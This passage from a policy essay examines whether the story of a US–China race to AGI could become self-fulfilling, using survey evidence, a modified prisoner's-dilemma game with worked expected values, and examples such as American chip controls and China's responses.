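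An anonymous survey of officials could avoid some of these problems, since respondents would have less to gain from exaggerating. But no one appears to have published a survey of a representative sample of American or Chinese officials, or of foreign-policy experts, on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance.

The existing large surveys are about the technology. Rendall and colleagues cite one from 2023 of 2,778 AI researchers, who estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI reaching that level. Many specialists therefore took one part of the case for the strong claim seriously. But these questions were not about countries, and a researcher who expects progress to speed up may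 also expect rivals to copy it.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) addresses the subject more directly by comparing American and Chinese statements, mainly about the most powerful forms of AI and the most extreme risks. These statements can show what people in each country are willing to say about AGI, but not how many officials agree, because officials who never think about AGI are not included.

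A useful survey would need separate questions about a large advantage and a permanent one, including when respondents expected each. In China, researchers would also have to convince officials that nobody could trace their answers, which may be impossible.

### How the story could come true

The story that countries are racing to lead in AI can start a race even if it is false. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were early to assess the dangers of the story itself as well as those of an actual race. The dangers they describe include the temptation to cut corners. Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

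The earlier prisoner's dilemma can't show how this would happen, because racing was the better choice there whatever the rival did. Suppose we swap two of its numbers. Each country now gets 4 points if neither races, and a country that races alone gets only 3, since it might lose control of its own AI. As before, each gets 2 if both race, and a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Each country now does best by making the same choice as its rival.

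Each leader's choice then depends on what they expect the other to do. A leader who sees a 20% chance that the rival is racing will hold back, because holding back has an expected value of 3.2 points and racing 2.8. If a commission or a company persuades the leader that the chance is 50%, holding back is worth 2 points and racing 2.5. Racing becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds one in three. Even a completely wrong warning can start the race, because the rival will see the new programme and make the same calculation.

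But the story has this effect only on some leaders. The country that holds back gets 0 because, under the strong claim, the winner dominates it. If it could mostly catch up later, as in the earlier version where it got 2.5 points, holding back would always be better. A score of 1.5 might represent the middle claim, that the loss is large but not permanent. At that score, a leader should race only if the chance that the rival is racing is above two in three, so a leader who holds the middle claim needs stronger evidence about the rival than one who holds the strong claim.

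Leaders who start with the middle claim might also come to hold the strong one. Suppose American leaders spend heavily and restrict chips because they fear that China wants AGI. Chinese leaders may reason that the Americans would not do this unless their laboratories had shown them something, and start their own programme. American leaders then see that programme and conclude that Beijing has independently reached the same view of AGI. Each government treats the other's behaviour as evidence about the technology, although only fear is driving it. Once both have large programmes, each will have agencies and companies whose budgets depend on leaders believing the strong claim.

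Misunderstanding could speed this up. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. An American official who holds the strong claim may see a new Chinese data centre as a bid for world domination, when the Chinese official who approved it wanted better hospitals. The Chinese official may in turn see American chip controls as an attempt to keep China poor.

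There are some signs of this process. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* says that American technology controls and China's responses already have a "snowball effect", and that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but it describes how the story could change a government's views by weakening the people inside it who argue for caution.

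American companies and officials have talked about an AI race since 2017, but Beijing's recent behaviour suggests that this talk has not drawn China far into one. In 2026, China was still turning away American chips and agreeing to a dialogue on AI risks.

Defenders of racing can also reply that China might start a race for its own reasons even if Americans stopped talking about one, and that a government that had accepted Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument could notice too late. This is a real risk, and Mao's secret decision in 1955 shows that China's leaders can hide a change of aim. An official who holds the strong claim may therefore think it safer to start racing even without evidence that China has started.
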